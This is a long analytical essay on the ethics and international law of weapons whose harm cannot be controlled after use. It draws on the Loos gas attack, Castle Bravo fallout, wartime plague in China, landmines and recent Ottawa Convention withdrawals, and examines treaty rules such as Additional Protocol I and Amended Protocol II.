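# The Ethics of Weapons Whose Harm Cannot Be Controlled After Use

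## What it means for a weapon's harm to be beyond control

*Uncontrollable harm* is harm that the user of a weapon can no longer direct, limit or stop after deployment. *Deployment* is the last act by which a person sets a weapon working, such as firing, releasing, laying or activating it. For example, fallout from a nuclear explosion travels, gas shifts with the wind, disease spreads from person to person, and a landmine stays live until someone steps on it. States have restricted some of these weapons by treaty for more than a century, but the reason for objecting to them is less clear. Losing control may be a moral fault in itself, or it may just be one of the things that make a weapon more dangerous to civilians.

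A rifle bullet also seems to fit the description, because the shooter cannot steer, slow or recall it after it leaves the barrel. Yet hardly anyone objects to rifles on that ground, so a gas cloud must differ from a bullet in some way other than being impossible to recall. If recall were all that mattered, most modern artillery would belong in the same class as plague. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) also describes homing torpedoes and missiles, in use since the Second World War, that nobody can recall after launch, although a person chose the target.

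### Anticipating, limiting and recalling

Control can be divided into three parts. A user *anticipates* a weapon's effects, *limits* them, and *recalls* the weapon by stopping its effects after deployment. Limits that the user builds in beforehand count as control because they continue to confine the harm after deployment.

A weapon can have any one of these without the other two. With a good forecast and a steady wind, a user can predict roughly which districts fallout will reach, but cannot confine it or stop it. A drifting sea mine with a timer has only limits. *Weapons that may Cause Unnecessary Suffering or have Indiscriminate Effects* (1973), a report by experts whom the International Committee of the Red Cross convened, cites a 1907 Hague convention that allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control. The layer of such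 a mine cannot predict which ship will touch it or call it back, but the danger ends within that hour. A hypothetical armed drone that searches a whole region without any boundary would have only recall, if its operator could not predict what it would strike but could shut it down by radio at any moment.

The bullet has the first two parts but lacks the third, recall. Its shooter knows roughly where it will go, and it is spent within seconds even if it misses. Recall would add very little, because the conditions the shooter relied on have no time to change. Over an hour or a year, the soldiers may leave, a family may move back, or the wind may shift. Recall therefore matters more the longer a weapon stays dangerous and the less its user could foresee. The same 1907 convention banned torpedoes that stay live after missing their mark, which makes sense on this view because such a torpedo is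 in effect a drifting mine.

All this partly resolves the puzzle, but it leaves open whether the gas cloud differs from the bullet in kind or only in having a much larger margin of error.

Control also requires people to use the means they have. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) objects that a weapon's user might have all the equipment for human control but no standing duty to activate it, and that a kill switch nobody will ever touch is not meaningful control. A switch that works more slowly than the weapon would also be inadequate.

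### Five ways of losing control

Harm can spread beyond the place where a weapon is used. The weather determines where gas and fallout go.

Harm can also continue long after an attack. Fallout keeps irradiating the ground it lands on, and the ICRC's experts noted in 1973 that people exposed to ionizing radiation may not fall ill for days, weeks or even years. By then, the attack may no longer serve any military purpose.

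A third way harm can escape control is by multiplying. Biological weapons use organisms that reproduce inside the person, animal or plant they infect, and some of the diseases then spread directly from person to person. A contagious germ can therefore start an epidemic whose size isn't limited by the amount in the shell, whereas a gas shell can do no more harm than its quantity of gas allows, however the wind blows. Control is harder still because symptoms can take between a day and a month to appear. The ICRC experts thought that users had poor control over such weapons in both space and time, and that this made the weapons less useful militarily. They judged chemical weapons more useful, partly because users can control them better and partly because their effects usually appear within a few hours.

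The victim triggers a mine or booby-trap, so the user chooses where the harm will happen but not who will be harmed or when. The user loses control even though the weapon stays in place and doesn't drift or multiply, because people move.

Lastly, a weapon may select its own targets. Once a person activates it, an *autonomous weapon* identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target and will probably not know what it is, or exactly when or where the strike will come. In some designs, the selection itself can change after deployment. The paper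 counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and a pressure mine does select its victims by weight, so the line between a weapon that a victim triggers and one that selects its targets is not sharp.

*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, disputes the idea that autonomy takes control away. It argues that an inanimate object cannot make decisions, so the person who activates the weapon still makes the decision to attack, even if the character of that decision changes with the scope the weapon has. That seems right about who decides, but autonomy can leave that person knowing very little about what the weapon will do after launch. The ICRC's formal position (2021) attributes the risk to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting" the effects, which are two of the three parts of control. The third, the ability to stop an attack, may remain. Some ship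 and vehicle defences that fire on incoming missiles automatically have a human supervisor who can cancel or suspend an attack.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

People who object to a weapon because it is uncontrollable often have another concern as well, and their arguments lead to different conclusions depending on that concern.

An inaccurate weapon tends to miss, but its harm may still be well confined. An unguided rocket with an ordinary warhead, fired at a large base in empty country, lands on or near the base, explodes, and does no further harm. A West German military manual of 1961 accepted inaccurate weapons in roughly this situation, where the target's position or size left little danger of disproportionate harm to civilians. A germ weapon, by contrast, can land precisely on a barracks and still cause harm that nobody can control. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate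 Attacks*, part of its study of customary law, concedes that users might direct biological weapons at military targets, but objects that the effects then escape the launcher's control. A 2014 ICRC text on explosive weapons in towns likewise distinguishes weapons too inaccurate to hit one military target from those whose effects nobody can control in time and space.

An unpredictable weapon can still be controllable. An experimental drone on a closed firing range may behave in surprising ways while an engineer has a working switch to shut it off. Fallout under a steady wind is fairly predictable, but that does not make it easier to stop.

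Whether harm is irreversible depends on what happens to the victim, not on how much control the user had. Death from a sniper's bullet is irreversible, even though the sniper had about as much control as war allows. An irritant gas that drifts off a battlefield into the next town is completely out of the user's control, but its harm is reversible if everyone there coughs for an afternoon and recovers.

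Destructive power is the hardest property to separate from loss of control, because nuclear weapons involve both. A very large conventional bomb dropped on an isolated fortress destroys a great deal within a known radius. A single mine on a footpath will maim a few people at most, but its user cannot control who they are. If the objection to nuclear weapons is really to the number of people they kill, it does not apply to the mine.

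### The rules that the argument draws on

Just war theory is the part of ethics that deals with when a war can be right and what fighters may do in one. Its rules of conduct closely resemble those of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

*Distinction* is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. As the ICRC's 1973 experts read it, an attack on a military target may carry some risk to civilians nearby, but a weapon that nobody can direct at such a target with any certainty breaks the rule. The experts also pointed out that soldiers can use any weapon indiscriminately. *Indiscriminate use* means using any weapon, even a rifle, in a way that does not separate military targets from civilians. An *indiscriminate weapon*, by contrast, is one that by its nature nobody can direct at a military target, or whose effects nobody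 can limit as the law requires. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* similarly separates weapons that the law bans outright from those it bans only in certain uses.

*Proportionality* is the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military advantage expected. Commanders have to apply it before they know how an attack will turn out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, the most obvious way is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add the results. Suppose gas released over a barracks has a 90% chance of staying there and harming no civilians, and a 10% chance of drifting over a village and killing 200 people. The expected toll is 0.1 × 200, or 20 deaths. According to the entry, this simple method hides problems that philosophers have not worked out. One of them, plausibly, is whether it matters that the actual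 toll will be either zero or 200, rather than the expected 20.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, including calling off an attack that proves unlawful. The treaty article quoted in the encyclopedia entry applies this duty to "the choice of means and methods of attack", so the duty begins before anyone fires. According to the entry, soldiers must keep reducing the risk to innocent people until doing more would burden them unreasonably. Soldiers planning to use gas can take some precautions, such as waiting for a better wind or choosing another weapon, but they can't call off the attack once they have released the gas.

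The doctrine of *double effect* holds that causing harm one foresees but does not intend can be permissible even where causing the same harm intentionally would not be. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while another bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Many people think that only the second pilot's attack is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that a lack of intent is not enough to justify the harm. The good aim must also be weighty enough, and plausible versions of the doctrine require the attacker to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The just war theorist Michael Walzer adds that attackers must be willing to accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm. The commander who releases gas does not intend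 the deaths in the village, so the doctrine does not immediately condemn the attack. It remains a question whether someone who has given up the means of reducing the harm can still claim to be minimising it.

### Two answers

On one view, a weapon's uncontrollability matters only because it puts civilians at risk. Gas is worse than a bullet because it is more likely to kill people uninvolved in the fighting, and because its user can be less sure how many of them it will kill. On this view, the lack of control would not be objectionable if the gas were released against an army in an uninhabited desert, with no civilians for hundreds of miles.

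The other view is that losing control is wrong in itself, apart from the risk it creates. The two views lead to different conclusions when the risks are equal. The gas attack above has an expected toll of 20. Suppose an accurate bomb on the same barracks would bring the same military gain and was certain to kill 20 civilians living next door. Someone who holds the first view, and who measures risk by expected deaths, has no reason to prefer either attack, but someone who holds the second has a reason to reject the gas, because its harm cannot be controlled.

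Statements that sound like the second view are easy to find. Pius XII (1954) told the World Medical Association that the use of atomic, chemical or bacteriological weapons must be rejected as immoral where the evil spreads so far that it wholly escapes human control. But he mentions annihilation in the next sentence, so the scale of the killing may be part of his reason. After a meeting of experts in August 2017, the ICRC wrote that it is not enough for humans to have developed, deployed and activated an autonomous weapon. There must also be a close enough connection between what the person activating it intends and what the attack does, which the ICRC presented as an ethical concern that goes beyond compliance with the law. One way it proposes to strengthen the connection is to require predictable and reliable weapons, which someone concerned only with the risk to civilians would also want.

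## Fallout, gas, disease and mines: how harm has escaped its users

In the gas attack imagined earlier, the cloud had a known 10% chance of drifting and killing 200 villagers. People who have actually used such weapons seldom knew the odds so precisely. Some badly misjudged what the weapon would do, while others judged it fairly well and used it anyway. Whether or not losing control is a wrong in itself, how much we blame them depends on what they knew and what they could still have done.

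### The wind at Loos

German troops began large-scale gas warfare at Ypres in April 1915. Five months later the British responded with their own gas attack at Loos, a mining village in northern France. General Douglas Haig, who commanded the attacking army, was short of artillery shells and counted on chlorine gas to make up for the shortage. His men were to open cylinders in their own front trenches and let the wind carry the gas to the Germans. The attack had to coincide with a French offensive on 25 September, so he could not wait long for good weather.

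Before dawn that day the air was almost still. An aide lit a cigarette, and Haig watched the smoke drift north-east, towards the German lines. At about 5.15 he gave the order to go ahead. He wrote in his diary that he was risking the gas blowing back onto his own crowded troops. His staff then telephoned a subordinate headquarters to ask whether it could still stop the release, and learned that word would not reach the front trenches in time.

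In the south the gas cloud moved towards the Germans and helped Scottish troops take Loos itself, but further north it lingered or drifted back into the British trenches. The officers in charge of the 2nd Division's cylinders did not want to open them, but the division's commander ordered them to proceed whatever the conditions. Robert Graves, who served in that division, describes in his memoir *Goodbye to All That* (1929) how gas officers reported a dead calm and were ordered to release the gas at all costs. Graves sometimes embellished his stories, but the British official history gives much the same account.

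The British counted about 2,600 gas casualties among their own men, of whom only seven died. These were a small share of the more than 50,000 British soldiers killed, wounded or missing in the battle.

Haig had named the danger himself, but he had no way to confine the gas and little evidence about the wind. The cigarette showed the wind at only one spot, miles behind a front about six miles long. Crews could close the valves to keep back any gas still in the cylinders, but nobody could do anything about the gas already in the air. In practice, the telephone was too slow for Haig to have the valves closed in time.

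Nearly all the people harmed by the stray gas at Loos were soldiers on the attacking side, so an objection to gas based only on harm to civilians barely applies there. The release can still be strongly criticized because a commander owes his own men reasonable care. But that criticism isn't specific to gas, since it would also apply to a badly planned infantry charge.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15. They had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion.

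The wind also contributed to the disaster, though most accounts put it down to that mistake. According to the US Defense Nuclear Agency's history of the test series (1982), forecasters told the commanders at a midnight briefing that the winds had become less favourable, and that some were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about a hundred miles to the east. The commanders confirmed the test. The United States had moved the people of Rongelap away in 1946, before exploding much smaller bombs at Bikini, but it moved nobody before the 1954 test. A bomb of the expected size would also have thrown a great deal of fallout into the same winds, so the error about the yield probably explains only part of the disaster.

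Within hours, white powder was falling on Rongelap, and children played in it. There were 64 people on the atoll and another 18 on neighbouring Ailinginae. The fallout then reached 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik, and later more than 150 people on Utrik, further east. Many of the Rongelap islanders vomited, lost hair and developed skin burns. Thyroid disease appeared years later, especially in those exposed as children, and a man who had been a year old in 1954 died of leukaemia in 1972. The islanders returned to Rongelap in 1957 but left again in 1985, fearing it was still dangerous.

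The *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing outside the danger zone the United States had announced. Ash fell on the deck for several hours, and the whole crew developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis, which he may have caught from blood transfusions during treatment. Even if hepatitis killed him, he would not have needed the transfusions without the test.

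The military could not recall the fallout, but it could have acted sooner to protect the people on Rongelap. It evacuated the Americans from Rongerik the day after the explosion and reached Rongelap the day after that, by which time the islanders had been eating and drinking contaminated food and water. An earlier evacuation, or even a radio warning to stay indoors and not drink from the rainwater tanks, would have reduced their dose. A user who has lost control of a weapon can therefore still have a duty to protect the people in its path.

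Many Marshallese believe the exposure was deliberate, partly because American doctors began studying the islanders almost at once. A presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments reported in 1995 that it had found no evidence that it was. If the suspicion were correct, Bravo would not be a case of lost control in the sense used here, because the harm would have been intended.

### Disease, or harm that multiplies

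Armies have seldom attacked with contagious disease, so there are fewer cases to examine. Japan's campaign in China during the Second World War is the main modern example. In October 1940 Japanese aircraft spread plague over Quzhou, a city in Zhejiang province. According to survivors and their lawyers, who later traced its path, a traveller carried the plague to the town of Yiwu in 1941, and it reached the village of Chongshan in the autumn of 1942. It killed about 400 people there, roughly a third of the inhabitants. In 2002 a Tokyo court refused the survivors compensation but accepted that Japanese units had used biological weapons in China.

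Japan's biological weapons seem to have infected its own troops as well. A Japanese prisoner told American interrogators that more than 10,000 Japanese troops fell ill and about 1,700 died in 1942 after overrunning an area their own side had contaminated. One prisoner's account is weak evidence for the numbers, but the basic story is easy to believe because the germs could infect soldiers on either side.

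The size of an epidemic is hard to anticipate because a small error in estimating how readily a disease spreads compounds with each round of infection. Errors about the size of a gas cloud don't compound in this way. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, a single case leads to a total of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *Rⁿ* cases after *n* rounds. Ten rounds produce about 171 cases if *R* is 1.5 and 2,047 if *R* is 2. An *R* one-third higher than a planner expected would therefore produce about twelve times as many cases.

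If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out by itself. At 0.5, one case leads on average to only one more in total. Quarantine, vaccination and treatment can all lower *R*, which gives people some control over an epidemic. But that control belongs to the victims' doctors and officials, and the attacker has no say in how well they do their work. An attacker who planned on a competent health service would be relying on the enemy to limit the harm.

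A better example of someone who sincerely tried to contain a disease comes from pest control rather than war. In 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, infected a couple of rabbits on his estate with myxomatosis, which kills rabbits but does not harm people. He wanted to get rid of the estate's rabbits and thought its wall would contain the disease. Within about two years myxomatosis had killed some nine in ten of the wild rabbits in France, and it went on to spread across much of Europe.

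The Japanese attacks are harder to use as evidence about loss of control, because the attackers wanted to kill civilians. The deaths in Quzhou would have been just as wrong if the plague had stopped at the city's edge. The deaths in Chongshan two years later resulted from losing control, but it isn't obvious whether they add a new kind of wrong or just more victims of the old one. The worry about control is clearer in Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons for the United States, which he justified by citing their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences."

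### Mines that outlast the war

A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine doesn't choose its victim and may never learn who it was if the mine explodes years later.

The latest annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Of these, 1,955 died, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The total covers all mines and explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and bombs, so it overstates the harm from anti-personnel mines alone. Home-made mines set off by their victims caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*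 (2026). Factory-made mines, the kind European governments now want to buy, therefore caused fewer than 1,530.

Most news coverage says that 84% of the casualties were civilians. As Boursorama's report makes clear, that percentage leaves out casualties whose status was not established. The 5,078 known civilians were 73% of all 6,929 casualties, so nearly three in four would still have been civilians even if everyone of unknown status had been a fighter. Children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age was known.

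Syria shows that the harm can come long after mines are laid. Its casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as people went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) says one of the report's co-authors called this "a post-war crisis" in comments to the Associated Press. Some of those who laid the mines have since died, fled or lost power, and if nobody kept a map, there may be no one left who knows where the mines are.

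Mines can be dug up, unlike fallout, but the work is slow. Croatia declared in March 2026 that it had finished clearing its minefields, some thirty years after its war ended. Since 1999, 32 members of the mine ban treaty have cleared all their known anti-personnel mines, but at least 65 countries and other areas have suspected or confirmed contamination. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that the amount of land made safe fell in 2025. Clearance eventually stops the harm, but mines have usually killed or injured people by then.

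### Why five governments took mines back

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. These were the first withdrawals, as Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat presiding over the members' annual meeting, noted with regret in the *Statement by the 22MSP President* (2025).

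All five governments cited worsening security, and all but Finland named Russia in their formal notices. Their reasons differed in emphasis. Finland wanted to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Latvia claimed that no alternative could replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Estonia called its withdrawal "limited and proportionate" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Poland argued that an opponent could exploit its "legal and moral restraint", leaving it at a grave disadvantage (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025).

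None of these governments denied that mines harm civilians. Lithuania made the fullest attempt to deal with the problem, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It promised fences, signs, warnings and monitoring by soldiers, and said it intended to record where the mines were and start clearing them as soon as active fighting stopped. These measures address much of what went wrong in Syria, where returning families walked into uncleared minefields.

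But the promises depend on Lithuania holding the ground. The mines are meant to slow an invasion, and if an invasion gets past them, the fences and signs will be behind enemy lines and the soldiers who were supposed to watch the minefield will have retreated. So the safeguards are most likely to fail in the war the mines are meant for. Lithuania could reply that Russian occupation would be far worse for its civilians than the mines, which may well be true. It would also be putting its own citizens at risk, and they, unlike the villagers of Rongelap, can vote out a government that judges the risk badly.

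Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention rather than withdrawing from it, and gave no reasons in the short notice that appears in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has cited Russia's extensive use of mines. It argues that the suspension is unlawful because the treaty does not allow one during a war. Ukraine could not have left the treaty during the war either, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends.

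Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned stockpile would equal about a quarter of the just over 55 million mines that members of the convention have destroyed since it began. A stockpile that deters an invasion might never be laid or hurt anyone.

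### Ignorance, recklessness and accepted risk

The cases differ in which part of control failed.

| Case | Anticipating | Limiting | Stopping after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loos | Haig foresaw the danger but not where the gas would blow back | The wind decided | Possible only for gas still in the cylinders, and the message came too late |
| Castle Bravo | Wrong about the yield; warned about the wind | The wind decided | Impossible for the fallout, though a faster evacuation would have reduced the harm |
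| Plague in China | The first deaths were the aim; nobody could predict the later spread | None | Only the victims' side could contain it |
| Anti-personnel mines | The kind of harm is well known, the victims are not | The place, but not the time or the person | Possible, but slow and often too late |

Limits failed or ran out in every case. Foresight varied much more, and blame depends mostly on foresight. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that American jurists published in 1962, distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Some ignorance is not even negligent, because nobody could reasonably have known better.

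The mistake about Bravo's yield came from ignorance and was probably honest, but the designers knew they were testing something new, so they had reason to leave a much wider margin for error. The decision to fire despite the wind looks more like recklessness, since the commanders had been warned and could have waited, as they did when weather postponed later tests in the same series. How harshly to judge them depends on how likely they thought dangerous fallout was to reach Rongelap, and they may have expected it to fall short.

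Both a person who accepts a risk and a person who is reckless know about the risk. The difference is whether the reason for taking it is good enough, and whether the person has done what they reasonably can to reduce it. Haig and the commander of the 2nd Division both knew that gas could blow back. Haig had some grounds for expecting a helpful breeze, and a whole offensive depended on his decision. The divisional commander had men in the trenches telling him that the conditions were wrong, and he could have left his division's cylinders shut while the rest of the army went ahead. Haig's decision was arguably an accepted risk, but the order to the 2nd Division is much harder to defend.

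Bravo also differs from the other cases because it was a test, not an attack, so the rules of distinction and proportionality, which govern attacks, do not fit. The absence of an enemy makes the decision harder to excuse. A commander in battle can sometimes say that waiting would have led to more deaths, whereas waiting at Bikini would mainly have delayed the test and cost money. The United States had also promised, under the trusteeship, to protect the islanders' health. Bravo is good evidence of how far fallout can travel and how wrong experts can be about it, but someone can believe a nuclear attack could be justified in a desperate war without defending anything that happened at Bikini.

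The governments that have taken up mines again cannot plead ignorance, because they have decades of casualty figures available to them. They say they are accepting a risk for the sake of national survival. Whether they are right depends partly on how much the mines would slow an invasion, and they assert this benefit in their notices without giving evidence. It also depends on who will be walking there afterwards. A child injured by a mine twenty years after the war may also have benefited from the country staying independent, but had no part in deciding whether that was worth the injury.

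## The legal rule against effects that cannot be limited

Governments wrote their first detailed rules on losing control of a weapon eight years before the gas attack at Loos, and those rules covered sea mines. Later rules cover weapons in general and depend more on how much harm civilians are likely to suffer.

### An hour for a drifting mine

Both navies in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 used contact mines, and some broke loose and drifted. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its civilians.

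The conference agreed the convention mentioned earlier, which required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour and banned torpedoes that stay live after a miss. It also allowed anchored mines to stay live only while their moorings held. The one-hour limit also restricted how far the danger could spread, since a mine drifting in a two-knot current would travel about two nautical miles in that time.

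The treaty text, which the US State Department publishes, also includes some vaguer duties. States promised to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to warn ship owners, though only "as soon as military exigencies permit".

The one-hour rule applied without any estimate of risk, so a drifting mine with no timer was unlawful even in waters that merchant ships never used. But the preamble gives the security of peaceful shipping as the purpose, so the delegates seem to have wanted control because it protected sailors. A fixed limit was easier to apply than a fresh judgement of the risk each time.

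The convention had large gaps. A state whose mines fell short of the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the rules applied in a war only if every country fighting in it had joined. The historical article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since and does not really cover modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. The convention has still influenced customary law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

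### Escaping "in time or space"

Half a century later, the ICRC's *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956) proposed a general rule in a chapter on "weapons with uncontrollable effects". Article 14 would have banned weapons whose harm could spread to an unforeseen degree, or could "escape, either in space or in time" from the user's control, and so endanger civilians. It named incendiary, chemical, bacteriological and radioactive agents, and also covered delayed-action weapons. Article 15 added that dangerous weapons should, so far as possible, carry a device that makes them harmless once they escape control, extending the 1907 idea to dangerous weapons in general.

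This draft would have banned any use of a weapon that endangered civilians, however large the military advantage. Governments dropped it largely because it would have outlawed most uses of nuclear weapons.

A 1976 US Air Force manual kept the wording about effects that "escape in time or space from the control of the user", but applied it only where those effects necessarily create risks to civilians that are excessive for the military advantage expected. The New York lawyer Charles Moxley, in *The Unlawfulness of the Use or Threat of Use of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes the passage as evidence that the United States accepts a ban on uncontrollable weapons. It does, but the ban is much weaker than the one the Red Cross had proposed. Suppose fallout from a strike on an enemy headquarters will drift over a farm and probably kill two people. The 1956 draft forbids the strike, while the manual allows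 it if the headquarters is important enough.

Moxley also quotes the manual's statement that proportionality rules out uncontrollable effects on "one's own combatants". Most rules in this area protect only civilians, but this one might have covered the British soldiers at Loos.

### Additional Protocol I, clause by clause

The main treaty rule is in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The article passed by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, objecting that paragraph 4 was so complex that it would seriously hamper a country defending itself against an invader. According to the ICRC, France later joined the Protocol without a reservation to that provision.

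Article 51(4)(b) covers attacks with a weapon or method that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Commentators' examples include bombs hung from free-floating balloons, like those Japan used against North America in the Second World War.

Article 51(4)(c) covers attacks with a weapon or method "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The clause concerns what happens after the weapon arrives, and biological weapons are the usual example. For either clause to apply, the attack must also be of a nature to strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

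The words "as required by this Protocol" make clause (c) hard to apply because they refer to limits without stating them. The ICRC concedes that the reasoning behind the clause "begs the question" of what the limits are. It looks to state practice for an answer, and finds that states have in mind weapons whose effects are both uncontrollable in time and space and likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. On that account, uncontrollable effects alone do not breach the clause. Gas released over an army in an uninhabited desert would not breach it, because civilians would be unlikely to be harmed, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids such an attack.

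Article 51(5)(b) contains the treaty's proportionality rule. It counts a disproportionate attack as indiscriminate, and it allows only a "concrete and direct" military advantage to be weighed against harm to civilians. The rule applies to every weapon, including rifles. If clause (c) referred only to this limit, it would add almost nothing, since Article 51(5)(b) already forbids each disproportionate attack.

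Clause (c) has a legal effect of its own only if it contains some limit that military advantage cannot outweigh. The ICRC (2020) takes roughly that position when it calls the bans in Article 51(4) "absolute and not subject to feasibility".

This matters in the earlier choice between attacking a barracks with gas or with an accurate bomb, each expected to kill 20 civilians. Suppose there were no treaty ban on gas, and the barracks were important enough that 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive. Proportionality would then permit both attacks, at least if lawyers measure harm by expected deaths. Clause (c) might still forbid the gas, because its user cannot keep it out of the village. But a military lawyer could reply that a cloud with a nine in ten chance of staying over the barracks is not "of a nature" to strike without distinction. The Protocol gives no probability at which that changes.

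Article 57(2)(b) covers recall, the third part of control. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The article does not require attackers to use weapons they can recall. When Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to call off the attack.

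That reading is reasonable, but it has the awkward result that Article 57(2)(b) requires less of a force if it chooses weapons it cannot recall. Article 57 also requires precautions in the choice of weapons, which partly closes this loophole. If a recallable weapon would do the same job with less danger to civilians, a commander needs a good reason for not using it.

Mines also raise the question of when the attack takes place. If it ends once the soldier has laid the mine, there is no attack left to call off when a school opens beside the minefield a year later. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol records a general feeling that an attack occurs whenever a laid mine directly endangers someone. If so, the duty to call off the attack lasts as long as the mine does, provided someone is still able to act on it.

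### Thirty days and one in a thousand

States regulate mines separately, in Protocol II to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they amended in 1996. Both versions of the protocol repeat much of the Article 51 definition but, as the ICRC points out, leave out the clause on effects that cannot be limited. The omission is striking because mines can stay dangerous for decades. Engineering standards in the amended version partly make up for the omission.

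The strictest rules apply to remotely delivered mines, which UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* defines as mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery, rockets, mortars or similar means. (Mines fired from less than 500 metres away on land can fall outside the definition.) Soldiers can't record exactly where each remotely delivered mine lands, so every anti-personnel mine of this type must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up, and a back-up self-deactivation feature, which leaves it inert when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out.

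The technical annex sets limits for both. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With the back-up included, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A force that scatters 10,000 of them could therefore leave up to 1,000 undestroyed after 30 days and up to ten working after 120 days. If the full 10% fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must disable at least 99% of those.

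These are design standards, and a badly made or badly stored batch may not meet them. They also do not protect anyone who steps on a mine in the first month. Like the one-hour rule of 1907, they set an approximate end date for a danger that would otherwise last for an unknown time.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need no timers if they are inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers watch. A state must also record its minefields and clear them without delay once active fighting stops. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all belong to this protocol and remain bound by it after leaving the Ottawa Convention. The protocol therefore already required much of what Lithuania promised on leaving, including the fences, the monitoring and the records. It also excuses a state from fencing and guarding its mines while enemy action has forced it out of the area, so the legal duty lapses in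 the same circumstances in which Lithuania's safeguards would fail.

### Unlawful weapon or unlawful use

Government experts meeting in Lucerne in 1974 all agreed that no one may use a weapon indiscriminately, but they disagreed about whether a weapon could be indiscriminate in itself (Watts, 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). Some held that the principle governed only how people use weapons, so nobody could condemn a weapon in advance for its properties. Others thought a weapon that could not be aimed accurately at military targets was unlawful whatever its user intended. Watts believes that Article 51(4) settled the matter in favour of the second group, and most lawyers now agree that some weapons are indiscriminate by nature.

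A state should not issue its forces a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. If only certain uses of a weapon are unlawful, the state can keep it and leave commanders to judge each attack.

The V-1, a German flying bomb, is a standard example of a weapon unlawful by nature, and British and American military manuals both cite it as indiscriminate. A compass and gyroscopes kept it on course, and a small propeller on the nose measured the distance flown and then tipped it into a dive. It could not reliably hit a target much smaller than a city. *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990) lists 6,184 British civilian deaths from flying bombs.

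But a V-1 fired at an army spread over twenty miles of desert would probably have hit something military or nothing. If a weapon is unlawful "by nature" only when it would be unlawful everywhere it could conceivably be used, the V-1 does not qualify, and hardly any other inaccurate weapon would.

Lawyers usually avoid this result by looking at normal use. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons*, say that the rule concerns the weapon itself, not a particular attack, and that a state reviewing a new weapon should consider the generic circumstances in which it intends to use the weapon. Germany built the V-1 to hit cities, so the V-1 fails this test. But an identical missile might pass if its makers said they meant it for deserts, even though armies sometimes use weapons in places their makers did not intend.

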